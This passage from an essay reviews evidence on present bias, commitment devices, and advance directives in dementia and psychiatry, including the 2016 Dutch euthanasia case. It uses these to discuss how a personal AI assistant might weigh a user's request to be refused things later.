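The payments also seem to have started a modest habit. In the later weeks, the people who had received the offer went 0.19 more times a week than the others. They apparently had not expected this. Both groups' forecasts fell as the term went on, probably because people had overestimated their free time, but the forecasts of those with the offer fell by 0.42 visits a week less. If they had expected to form a habit, they would have allowed for it from the start, and the two groups' forecasts would have fallen equally. So besides overestimating their willpower, people underestimated how much practice would change them. Most of the habit disappeared over the winter break.

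### Borrowers who know themselves

A study of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, suggests that people have some ability to predict their own lapses. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked customers of a large payday lender how likely they were to borrow again, then compared the answers with what happened. The least experienced quarter underestimated the likelihood, while the rest were right on average. The researchers also surveyed experts, who expected borrowers to be far too optimistic about avoiding another loan.

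As a group, these borrowers did not share the gym-goers' consistent bias, though individuals may still have forecast badly, because one person's optimism can cancel another's pessimism in the average. Experience probably explains some of the difference. A payday loan falls due within weeks, and a borrower who cannot repay it learns at once that her plan has failed. A missed gym visit is easy to overlook, and there is always next month to make it up. But experience alone doesn't correct everyone's forecasts, as the Berkeley forecasts after a month of practice show.

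### Changes over years

People get far less practice at predicting how ten years will change them than at predicting their appetite, which returns several times a day. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past decade or would change in the next. At every age, people reported having changed a good deal but expected to change relatively little. In one of the studies, people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

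This comparison sets forecasts beside memories, and people's memories of their own past are unreliable. Read and van Leeuwen mention research in which people who believed that age makes everyone more conservative remembered having been more liberal than they had been.

A subtler problem is that a person can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose she rates her sociability at 5 out of 10, and it is equally likely to be 4 or 6 in ten years. Her best guess is 5, so her predicted change is 0, although she will certainly change by 1. Looking back, she would know which way she had moved and report a change of 1, so a gap between predicted and remembered change would appear even without any illusion. This objection applies less to the concert prices, because a person's liking for a current favourite has much more room to fall than to rise.

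How much people change depends on what one measures. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that personality traits shift across adulthood, generally towards more self-control and longer-term thinking, and that older people give more weight to close relationships. Broad values such as security and benevolence are more persistent, though much of the evidence for this is about whole societies. If the same holds for individuals, an instruction based on someone's broad values should last longer than one based on her current tastes or temperament. Parfit's Russian was unusual in expecting his ideals to fade, and he based that expectation on an observation about other people.

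Healthy people are bad at predicting how they would rate life with an illness or disability. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study that used a scale on which 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who were not patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, but dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Other researchers found the same pattern for colostomies, in which surgeons divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen.

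The gap between how patients rate their quality of life and what healthy people predict grew when researchers made the rating scale more precise. This suggests that the gap isn't just a result of patients using the scale differently after years of illness. Researchers can also check predictions by following the same people over time. In one study, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who got a kidney were less happy than they had predicted, and those who didn't were happier. The usual explanation is that people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances. When researchers prompted healthy people to think about adaptation, their predictions sometimes moved closer to what patients report.

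Dialysis is still harmful, and a patient who rates her life at 0.56 may give up a great deal to be rid of it. But a healthy person who writes that she would rather die than live on dialysis may be imagining that life very differently from how patients experience it. Whether her wishes stay the same as she falls ill is a separate question.

### Which instructions rest on good forecasts

Alice's ban on fast food is among the safer cases, because she has faced this temptation often and recently. Her assistant could make it safer still by asking her to confirm the ban when she is hungry. In the snack study, 22 per cent of people who were hungry, and knew they would be hungry again, still ordered fruit for the following week. They can't have failed to imagine being hungry, because they already were. If Alice confirms the ban only after meals, the assistant has reason to give it less weight.

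When an instruction depends on a person's future effort, the assistant should check it against her past behavior. If she tells the assistant to buy a year's gym membership because she will go three times a week, her attendance over the past few months is a better guide to how often she will go than her confidence. The assistant should show her those figures before it buys the membership. It shouldn't ignore what she wants just because she overestimates how often she will go, since someone who goes once a week may still sincerely wish to go three times.

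Instructions about states a person has never experienced have the weakest basis. Someone who has never been in severe pain, or lived for months with a serious disability, is guessing how it will feel. She can still know which treatments she disapproves of on principle, and her later self is not necessarily a better judge of that. But if she later goes through the experience and can still describe it, her report is evidence her earlier self didn't have, and an agent should use it even if she had asked the agent not to listen.

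## Whether people want to be bound, and whether binding helps them

Alice decided on her own to ask her assistant to refuse her. Over the past two decades, economists have offered savers, smokers and workers similar restrictions on their later choices, to see how many accept and whether accepting helps them. Many of these offers carried no reward, so a person who accepted could only lose money or access to it. In theory, only people who know that they are present-biased should accept on those terms.

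### Locked accounts and forfeited deposits

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 current and former clients a special savings account. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one but locked the money away until the client reached a date or savings target they had chosen. Clients could withdraw early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 people, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

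After a year, the balances of clients who had received the offer had grown on average by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, or about 80 per cent of their starting balances. This difference is only weakly significant (at the 10 per cent level), and the growth was not reliably larger than among clients whom the bank had merely visited and encouraged to save. There is firmer evidence that the offer made clients more likely to increase their savings at all, by 10 percentage points compared with the control group and 6 compared with those who got only encouragement.

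After a year, half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The bank charged no penalty for not adding more, but a client who had locked her savings until they reached a certain amount couldn't withdraw them just because she had given up on the goal. Only 6 of the 62 accounts with this rule had reached their target. Another 110 accounts had passed the date their owners had chosen, and in 109 of them the owners left the money where it was, out of either satisfaction or inertia.

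Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though this too is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among men there was no reliable difference. Ashraf and colleagues also consider whether some clients wanted to keep the money from their relatives, a purpose for which a locked account is useful even to someone with perfect self-control.

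The same bank later tried a harsher device on smokers. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), bank staff approached smokers in the street and invited them to deposit their cigarette money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Eleven per cent signed up. They staked an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

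Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the six-month test. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3/0.11). In a surprise test at twelve months, with no money at stake, the difference was still between 3.4 and 5.7 points, when only 9 to 15 per cent of the control group had quit. But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit. They had staked less than those who succeeded, and some told the researchers they had at least cut down.

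The money may not account for the whole effect. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of development economists, notes that some clients also had frequent visits from deposit collectors, and nobody knows how much those visits helped. A separate group of smokers received cards with unpleasant pictures to look at during cravings, which had no effect on quitting. More than 99 per cent accepted the cards but about 5 per cent were still using them a year later, so accepting a free offer is weak evidence that a person will use it.

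### Penalties that people choose day by day

Unlike the smokers, who signed once and waited six months for the result, the workers in *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) had many chances to choose during a 13-month experiment at an Indian data-entry firm. The study covered 102 employees, who normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target and earn the normal rate if they reached it, but only half if they fell short. A worker who set a target of 5,000 fields and entered 4,900 correctly would get 73.50 rupees instead of 147.

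Workers chose a target 36 per cent of the time, even though it could never increase what they earned for a given amount of work. Kaur and colleagues estimate that accepting a target raised output by 6 per cent, as much as an 18 per cent increase in the piece rate would have.

They also had a separate sign of which workers needed help. The firm paid weekly, and workers produced 8 per cent more on payday than at the start of the pay week, as present bias predicts, because the reward was closer. Workers with an above-average payday effect were 49 per cent more likely to choose targets. Many workers experimented early on, but after two months those with high payday effects were 20 percentage points more likely to choose targets than those with low ones. Choices between sums of money at different dates, the usual laboratory measure, did not predict either the payday effect or the choice of targets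 well.

Workers wanted targets about equally on the evening before and on the morning itself. If distance makes people more willing to bind themselves, they should have wanted targets more the evening before. Kaur and colleagues suggest that by morning workers knew more about the day ahead, such as how fast the network was running. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often the evening before.

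Frank Schilbach, in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), found stronger demand for commitment among 229 low-income male workers in the Indian city of Chennai. They took a daily breath test for three weeks, and some could choose between a flat payment and one that paid 120 rupees each day they arrived sober and 60 each day they did not. About half preferred the conditional payment even when the flat one was also 120 rupees, so they could only lose money by choosing it. The incentives for sobriety raised savings by about 50 per cent.

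### Exercise and phones

In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2015), Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor tested whether people would bind themselves to keep up a habit. They studied 1,000 employees of a large American company. Some were paid to use the company gym for four weeks, and part of that group could then sign a contract staking their own money on continuing to go, with the money going to charity if they failed. About 12 per cent of those offered the contract signed it. The payments alone had little lasting effect, but the group offered the contract was still exercising more several years later. Since so few people signed, the contract must have greatly increased how much they exercised, unless the offer itself encouraged people who turned it down.

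Limits on phone use are far more popular. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an app for limiting their own future screen time. Nearly four in five used it to set limits. On average, people with the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps, a fall of 16 per cent. Users forfeited no money when they reached a limit, and many could postpone it after a short wait.

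This trial is the closest of these to Alice's case, because the software refuses users something they have asked it to refuse. It suggests that Alice is not unusual in wanting such help when it is free, but it doesn't show that people would accept a refusal they couldn't get around.

### Binding oneself too loosely

The smokers who failed lost their deposits, but they may have smoked less. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John found a worse outcome among savers in the Philippines. A bank offered them an account in which they promised regular deposits and chose the penalty for stopping, and just over a quarter accepted. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and paid the penalty.

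John's explanation is that many of them knew they had a problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties that were too small. Suppose the gym-goer from the earlier examples believes that her β is 0.7 when it is really 1/2. She expects the visit to be worth −6 + 0.7 × 8, or −0.4, to her on Monday, so she agrees to pay an immediate forfeit of 0.5 if she stays at home. When Monday comes, the visit is worth −2, so she stays at home and pays the forfeit. A naive person would also have stayed at home but paid nothing, while a fully sophisticated one would have chosen a forfeit above 2 and gone.

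In John's data, people who seemed fully aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account, perhaps because they saw that the penalty was too small to make them keep saving. If so, the offer attracted some of the people it was most likely to hurt. A larger penalty would have made more of them stick to their plans, but people who couldn't save because they fell ill or lost a job would also have lost more money.

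### Why so few people accept

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 14 trials of contracts with penalties, in which take-up averaged 22 per cent and ranged from 11 to 73. That seems low if present bias is common. The obvious explanation is that people are naive about their own bias, but Laibson argued in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015) that people who understand themselves perfectly may also refuse. Binding oneself has costs, and it removes the freedom to respond when circumstances change.

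In the gym-goer's case, even a small chance of illness can make a binding commitment a bad choice. On Sunday, with β at 1/2, an ordinary Monday visit is worth +1 to her. If she is ill on Monday, the effort rises from 6 to 20 and the visit is worth ½ × (−20 + 8), or −6. If the chance of illness is q, an unbreakable commitment to go is worth (1 − q) − 6q, or 1 − 7q, so she should refuse it when q is more than one in seven. If arranging the commitment also takes effort worth 0.3 on Sunday, the threshold falls to one in ten.

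A person who refuses to be bound may therefore be naive, have no self-control problem, or have a serious one but value her freedom more. Laibson's argument also fits the pattern of the trials fairly well. People were most willing to accept phone limits, which cost them nothing if they failed, and least willing to stake weeks of cigarette money on a test half a year away. The comparison is rough, since the trials also differed in whom they recruited and how.

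### Contracts to do more and contracts to do less

Acceptance is ambiguous too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a sum of money with no conditions and the same sum only if they went a minimum number of times. Many chose the condition, and it increased their attendance. This looks like demand for commitment from people who know they go too little.

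The researchers then offered the same people the opposite contract, which paid only if they went to the gym fewer than a certain number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. A person can hardly need protection both from skipping the gym and from visiting it too often. Some presumably misjudged what the contract was worth to them, and others may have agreed because someone offered it.

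Carrera and colleagues also measured how time-inconsistent people were and how inconsistent they believed themselves to be. Neither measure was strongly related to who accepted the contracts. Demand fell among members who were given information that made them more aware of their overoptimism about attendance. If people accepted because they understood their weakness, demand should have risen. Although people exercised more, the researchers estimate that offering the contracts left them worse off on balance.

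DiTraglia and colleagues mention another study, by Sally Sadoff and colleagues (2019), in which the people with the most time-inconsistent preferences were the least likely to want commitment. The main evidence on the other side comes from the data-entry workers, among whom those with larger payday effects chose targets more often. But that link strengthened over months in which they could choose repeatedly and see how each target affected their pay. Gym members who answer a researcher's questions once have no such experience, so their acceptances may contain more noise, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

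### Binding people who would have refused

Trials of voluntary contracts cannot show how binding would affect the people who decline it. DiTraglia and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this among about 4,500 pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City in 2012. Borrowers handed over gold and received 70 per cent of its value in cash, at 7 per cent interest a month. The usual contract let them repay at any time within 90 days, with 15 days' grace. A structured contract required three equal monthly payments and charged a late fee of 2 per cent of any missed payment. Each day, a computer assigned each branch to offer only the usual contract, only the structured one, or a choice between them.

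Under the usual contract, borrowers defaulted on 44 per cent of loans, losing their gold and anything they had already repaid. Requiring structured payments cut defaults by 7.7 percentage points and reduced the average cost of a loan, including lost gold, by 19 per cent, from 942 pesos to 759. When borrowers could choose, only 11 per cent took the structured contract.

Comparing the three groups shows how the structured contract affected people who would have refused it. Requiring the contract lowered the average cost by 183 pesos, whereas offering it lowered the cost by 12. People who wanted the contract had it in both groups, so if it works the same way whether chosen or imposed, the difference of 171 pesos must come from the 89 per cent who did not want it. That is about 192 pesos each (171/0.89). Those who chose the contract saved an estimated 112 pesos, but there were too few of them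 to tell whether they gained more or less than the others.

Borrowers whom the researchers classed as present-biased were no more likely than others to choose structured payments, and requiring the payments did not reliably save them more money. The test was weak because it relied on hypothetical choices about money, in which present bias is hard to measure. Overconfidence may explain more than present bias does. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 per cent on average, and 72 per cent said they were certain. Among borrowers who would have refused the structured contract, requiring it saved an estimated 216 pesos for those who were certain and 46 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. But certainty did not predict who would refuse.

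On other days, the branches asked borrowers to sign a personal promise to pay monthly, with no fee for breaking it. When signing was optional, a third agreed. The promises had no detectable effect, whether optional or required, though the estimates are imprecise. The small fee and its enforcement seem to have mattered more than the schedule.

Borrowers who paid less were not necessarily better off. Most had pawned their gold to meet an urgent expense, and early repayments left them with less cash. If they had to borrow at 7 per cent a month to make those payments, the average saving falls to 107 pesos. DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that impatience alone would justify the usual contract only for a borrower who discounted the future at more than 1,000 per cent a year. But some borrowers may have lost out even though the average borrower saved. On the weakest assumptions, the data show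 only that at least 28 per cent paid less under the structured contract.

The lender had little reason to offer structured payments outside the experiment, because it earns more when borrowers default. It lends 700 pesos against gold worth 1,000, so it gains 300 from a default but only about 158 in interest if the borrower repays on the last day. Laibson's teachers and employers impose useful rules that people would not have asked for, whereas a pawnbroker profits from giving borrowers more freedom than they can manage. A borrower's own agent would not have that conflict of interest, but it would still have to account for the nine borrowers in ten who turned down the better-performing contract.

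### How much a request to be bound tells an agent

An agent that receives a request to be bound learns what the person wants at that moment. How much it learns about whether binding will help her depends on how many people ask even though it would not help them. Suppose a restriction would help 20 out of 100 people. If 60 per cent of those 20 ask for it, and 25 per cent of the other 80 do too, the agent receives 12 requests from people the restriction would help and 20 from people it would not. In this invented example, a request nearly doubles the chance that binding will help, from 20 to 37.5 per cent, but most of the people who ask would still not be helped.

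Alice's request deserves more weight than a gym member's signature on a contract, because she made it unprompted. It would deserve even more if she asked the assistant to continue after a few weeks of the ban and several refusals. If she regularly plans salads in the morning and buys burgers at night, her behaviour also supports the request, just as payday effects supported the workers' choice of targets. If she hardly ever orders fast food, the assistant should ask what she hopes the ban will do.

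The assistant must also consider whether this ban would work. Alice may sincerely want help but choose a restriction too weak to hold her, as John's savers did. If the assistant refuses and she orders the same burger through another app, she pays a delivery fee and gains nothing. That is cheaper than losing a deposit, so the assistant can reasonably try her plan before it is sure the plan will work. It should tell her how often she got around the ban, because she may not have kept count.

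People who never ask to be bound may need help too. An assistant arranging a pawn loan should not infer from a borrower's silence that flexible repayment suits her. It can tell her that borrowers in the Mexican trial defaulted far more often than they expected, and that monthly payments lowered the average cost. She may have a reason to keep her cash for now, so the assistant should ask before recommending either contract.

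## Advance instructions in dementia and mental illness

In an advance directive, a person can state what treatment she wants or refuses if she develops dementia, or appoint someone to decide for her. She may no longer understand the directive by the time doctors read it, so unlike a pawnshop borrower who regrets her contract, she may not be able to say she regrets it and choose differently next time.

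The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the order of priority that most lawyers and ethicists accept. While a patient can decide competently, doctors follow her decision. Once she can't, whoever decides for her should follow her directive. If she left none, they should try to work out what she would have chosen. If they know too little about her to do that, they should ask what would be best for her. This order suits a patient who is permanently unconscious, since she has no present wishes to conflict with her earlier ones. It is much harder to defend when the patient is awake and seems to want something else.

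Dementia and episodic mental illness both produce this conflict. An important difference is that someone with bipolar disorder usually regains the capacity to make decisions once an episode ends, whereas someone with advanced dementia does not.

### Dworkin's argument from Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with advanced dementia. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who had met her, described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts the hypothetical that Dworkin then added. Suppose Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing all treatment except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought that such a life would lack what makes life worth living. If she now caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably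 cure, should her doctors give them to her?

Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in seeing the things one values come about. An experiential interest lapses when the person can no longer enjoy its object, so nobody owes an adult the dolls she wanted as a child. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cares about his beautiful wooden boat. It makes sense for others to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. In the same way, Margo still has an interest in not ending her life in dementia, though she no longer understands it.

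Dworkin also relied on precedent autonomy, the claimed right to have one's earlier competent decisions respected after one can no longer decide competently. In his view, Margo's earlier decisions govern only because she has lost the general ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she is. People who merely find a medical decision too complicated keep their authority over their lives.

The boat example makes Dworkin's argument look easier than it is, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while honouring Margo's directive would deprive her of a life she enjoys. Her critical interest may well survive, as Dworkin says, but still be too weak to justify that.

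### Replies on behalf of the present patient

In 1986, before Dworkin's book appeared, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected to giving directives this kind of authority. She argued that a doctor deciding about antibiotics can affect only the patient's present and future. If the patient once had interests that nobody satisfied, that is unfortunate, but it is too late to change, and the doctor should look after the patient as they are now. On this view, Margo's doctor should treat her pneumonia.

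Dworkin's distinction lets him answer part of this objection. The doctor can't change what Margo has experienced, but he can still affect whether her whole life goes as she wanted. The rest of Dresser's objection is about how much weight that should carry. Agnieszka Jaworska, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues in unpublished work that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while survival matters enormously to someone who is enjoying life.

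Jaworska's best-known argument concerns patients who are less severely ill than Margo. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she separated the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them, which Dworkin had combined. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family or about helping others, yet be too confused to plan a visit. Suppose she once prized independence above everything and refused life-prolonging treatment for that reason. She has since stopped caring about independence, but she still loves her children and wants to see them. On Dworkin's view, her old refusal stands because she cannot run her own life. Jaworska thinks that her present values should take priority, and that whoever decides for her should do the planning she can't.

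This seems the better view of such patients. People with physical disabilities keep authority over their decisions even when they rely on others to carry them out, and it is hard to see why people with failing memories should be different, so long as they still hold the value in question. But it is difficult to tell whether they do. A woman who brightens when her daughter arrives may value the relationship, or may only enjoy the company. Seana Shiffrin avoids this question by setting a lower standard. She argues that autonomy includes controlling one's own experience by making choices, so anyone who can still choose has a claim to have her choices respected. Dworkin's defenders reply that a choice expressing a person's values matters far more than a passing preference.

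*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* raises the further objection that respecting someone's autonomy requires honouring only the desires that person has now. A patient under anaesthetic still has her desires in the ordinary sense and will act on them when she wakes up, whereas Margo has lost hers. The paper acknowledges that people with severe dementia occasionally "wake up" with their old attitudes intact, so a doctor can't always be sure that a desire has gone for good.

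### Whether the later patient is the same person

Dresser also drew on the theory of personal identity that Parfit applied to his example of the Russian nobleman. If identity depends on psychological continuity, severe dementia may leave a different person in the same body. The directive to let the patient die would then have come from someone else.

Few people accept this in practice. If the earlier Margo had ceased to exist, her husband would be a widower, and the woman in the nursing home would have no claim to her pension. The argument also undermines the fear that leads people to write directives, since someone who dreads dementia expects to be the person who has it. And because dementia develops gradually, there seems to be no particular day on which the first person ends and the second begins.

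David DeGrazia replies that losing the capacities of a person need not mean going out of existence, because a human being may not be essentially a person. If she is essentially a conscious mind of some simpler kind, she can survive losing her reasoning as she survived acquiring it in childhood. A defender of the psychological theory can answer that such a drastic change might still produce someone new. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept this possibility but do not think it always defeats the directive. If the new individual is a person, nobody else may decide her fate. If she is not, they suggest that the earlier person has something like a property right over her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. But the comparison fails because, unlike a corpse, she can suffer and enjoy things.

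Jeff McMahan raises a similar problem without claiming that dementia replaces one person with another. He argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological ties to it weaken. Margo is still the same person, but her earlier plans have less claim on her now than a healthy woman's plans have on that woman a year later. McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier self, because she was rational and her interests belonged to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in going on living, which Dresser and Jaworska deny.

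### The Dutch case of 2016

In the Netherlands, doctors and courts had to settle such a conflict for a patient who had asked for death, not merely for an end to treatment. Dutch law lets a doctor perform euthanasia if the case meets several requirements, including a voluntary and well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, the law has allowed a written request to replace a spoken one when the patient can no longer express her will. The other requirements then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes).

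Buijsen's *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* describes the case of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis, the woman wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She often told her family that she wanted to die, but always added "but not now". After she entered a nursing home in The Hague, her husband asked the doctor there to carry out the request. One witness had found the woman cheerful, and she told the doctor several times that things were not bad enough yet.

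The doctor consulted two independent physicians and went ahead in April 2016. She secretly put a sedative in the patient's coffee. The patient drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, then woke and tried to sit up while the drug was going in. The patient's family held her down while the doctor finished. The doctor later said that she would have continued even if the patient had said she did not want to die, because dementia had made such statements meaningless.

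Five bodies ruled on her conduct:

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The request was unclear, and the doctor should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning |
| District Court of The Hague | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Upheld the District Court's judgment and set aside the disciplinary board's |

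The committee and the disciplinary boards thought that a directive containing the words "when I consider the time right" could not replace a spoken request. The District Court replied that this reading would make the document worthless, since it would apply only while the patient could still ask for herself. It also found that the doctor had no duty to ask a patient with such severe dementia whether she wanted to live.

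The procurator general, a senior law officer, took both cases to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, so the rulings had no legal consequences for the doctor (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020). The judges held that doctors may interpret a written request using everything that shows what the patient meant, but they did not make the request decisive. According to the court's English summary (2020), a doctor may not act if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition differs from the one she described, and may act only after finding that she is suffering unbearably.

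Buijsen criticises the Court for relying on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioning the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states that allow euthanasia to protect people who cannot decide freely and with full understanding. He concedes that the Court may have reached the right interpretation but thinks it failed to show this. His objection is serious because the statute allows a written request only when the patient can no longer "express her will". Read literally, that might cover only someone in a coma, but the woman in The Hague was still saying "not now".

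The regional review committees (RTE) relaxed their guidance in November 2020. Doctors no longer had to agree the time or manner of death with a patient who couldn't understand the subject, and could consider giving a sedative beforehand if the patient was likely to become agitated (DutchNews.nl, *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients*, 2020). Prosecutors disputed the changes the following year, partly over whether the courts or the committees should make the final decision (DutchNews.nl, 2021). In December 2021, the doctors' association KNMG dropped its advice to members against euthanasia for patients they couldn't communicate with (DutchNews.nl, *Doctors’ association changes euthanasia guidelines for ‘complex cases’*, 2021).

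Under the RTE's Euthanasia Code of 2022, a patient who later objects to euthanasia while she can still decide about it may have revoked her request. If she objects after losing that ability, she has not revoked it, but her objection may show that she is not in the situation she foresaw. The doctor must also establish that she is suffering now, and can't infer this from her having reached the stage of dementia she dreaded. The RTE reissued the Code in January 2026 and changed only a limited number of points, according to the foreword to *EuthanasieCode* (2026).

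The Dutch rule therefore requires both the earlier request and present suffering. A cheerful patient like Margo would not qualify, even if she had signed a request. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a nursing-home patient whose children pressed for euthanasia because she had put her wish in writing. Her doctor saw no suffering, said she was lying comfortably in bed, and refused. The centre's adviser supported his decision.

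Such deaths remain rare. Doctors reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia in 2025, of which 499 involved dementia, and all but seven of those 499 patients could still decide competently, according to the RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*. A geriatric specialist quoted by NL Times said that when patients can't, their suffering has to be visible, for example as hours of crying every day. Many doctors advise patients to ask for euthanasia while they are still competent. This avoids the conflict, but someone who can't rely on her directive may choose to die months earlier than she would have liked.

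### Advance refusals and lasting powers of attorney in England

Refusing treatment in advance is far less controversial than requesting death, and English law gives a refusal more force. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, lets an adult refuse a specified treatment in advance, but not demand one. A valid and applicable refusal binds doctors as if the person had made it when the treatment was proposed. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, they must put the refusal in writing, say that it applies even if their life is at risk, and sign it before a witness.

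Section 25 contains the main safeguard. A refusal is invalid if the person has withdrawn it while she had capacity, or has done "anything else clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. Withdrawal requires capacity, but the section does not require it for inconsistent behaviour, so one could argue that what a patient does after losing capacity can count too. A refusal also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that circumstances she did not anticipate have arisen and would have affected her decision. Margo's lawyers could appeal to that rule if she had assumed that dementia would make her miserable, but not if she had written that she would refuse antibiotics however happy she was.

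The Act also lets a person appoint someone to decide for her, through a lasting power of attorney. A health and welfare attorney can act only once the person lacks capacity to make the decision herself. He must act in her best interests, which includes considering her past and present wishes and feelings. He can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if she expressly authorised him to. If she appoints him after making an advance refusal and gives him authority over the same treatment, his authority replaces the refusal.

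An attorney can look at the patient and talk to her doctors, which a document can't do. For this reason the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, favoured appointing a trusted person over trying to settle treatment in advance. But in the Dutch case, the woman's husband knew her well and wanted to respect her earlier fears, and "not now" was still open to more than one interpretation. Appointing an attorney settles who decides, but the attorney must still make the choice that Dworkin and Dresser disagree about. Anyone who appoints an attorney should say whether her earlier values or her later contentment should come first.

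### How stable treatment choices are

Directives would be easier to trust if people's choices about treatment rarely changed. In the best-known review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies from which they could calculate how often choices stayed the same. In 17 of these, more than 70 per cent of choices did. Seriously ill patients changed their minds less often than healthy older people, and choices to refuse treatment were more stable than choices to accept it. The reviewers found no consistent link between changes in patients' health and changes in their choices.

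A figure of 70 per cent means that up to three choices in ten may be out of date, which is worrying when the decision is about life and death. How worrying depends on what researchers count as a change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a review of studies published after 2014, counts a patient's choice as unstable if it changes even once during a study. Suppose each patient has a one in ten chance of giving a different answer at each new interview. After one follow-up, 10 per cent would count as unstable, but after five the figure would be 41 per cent, even though no patient had become more likely to change their mind. Some of the patients counted as unstable would have returned to their first answer.

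*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and measured how important various aims were to them. Only 61 per cent gave a stable rating to extending life, compared with at least 80 per cent for each of the other five aims, such as being comfortable and remaining independent. Almost everybody rated comfort as important at the start, so there was little room for disagreement between interviews. The comfort ratings may therefore be only weak support for writing directives about broad aims instead of particular treatments. A directive asking for comfort would also give a doctor little guidance on whether to treat Margo's pneumonia.

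People judge treatment differently when they imagine an illness than when they have one. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or continued dialysis in their current health, but fewer would accept them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent. Some may reasonably want less treatment if their health gets much worse. Others may be making the same mistake as the healthy people who underestimated how highly patients on dialysis rate their lives.

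The research also covers a narrow group of people. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most studies involved white people living at home in North America or Europe. Patients also have to be able to answer questions to take part, so these figures show how often people revise their choices while they still can. That gives a doctor good reason to ask a patient with early dementia to review her directive regularly, but it can't show what Margo would choose if she could understand the question.

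### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder often know from experience what they will want when they are ill. During a manic episode, someone may spend her savings, stop sleeping and refuse treatment because she has never felt better. When she recovers, she may wish that somebody had stopped her sooner. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a psychiatric self-binding directive as one in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis. Psychiatrists often call this a Ulysses contract.

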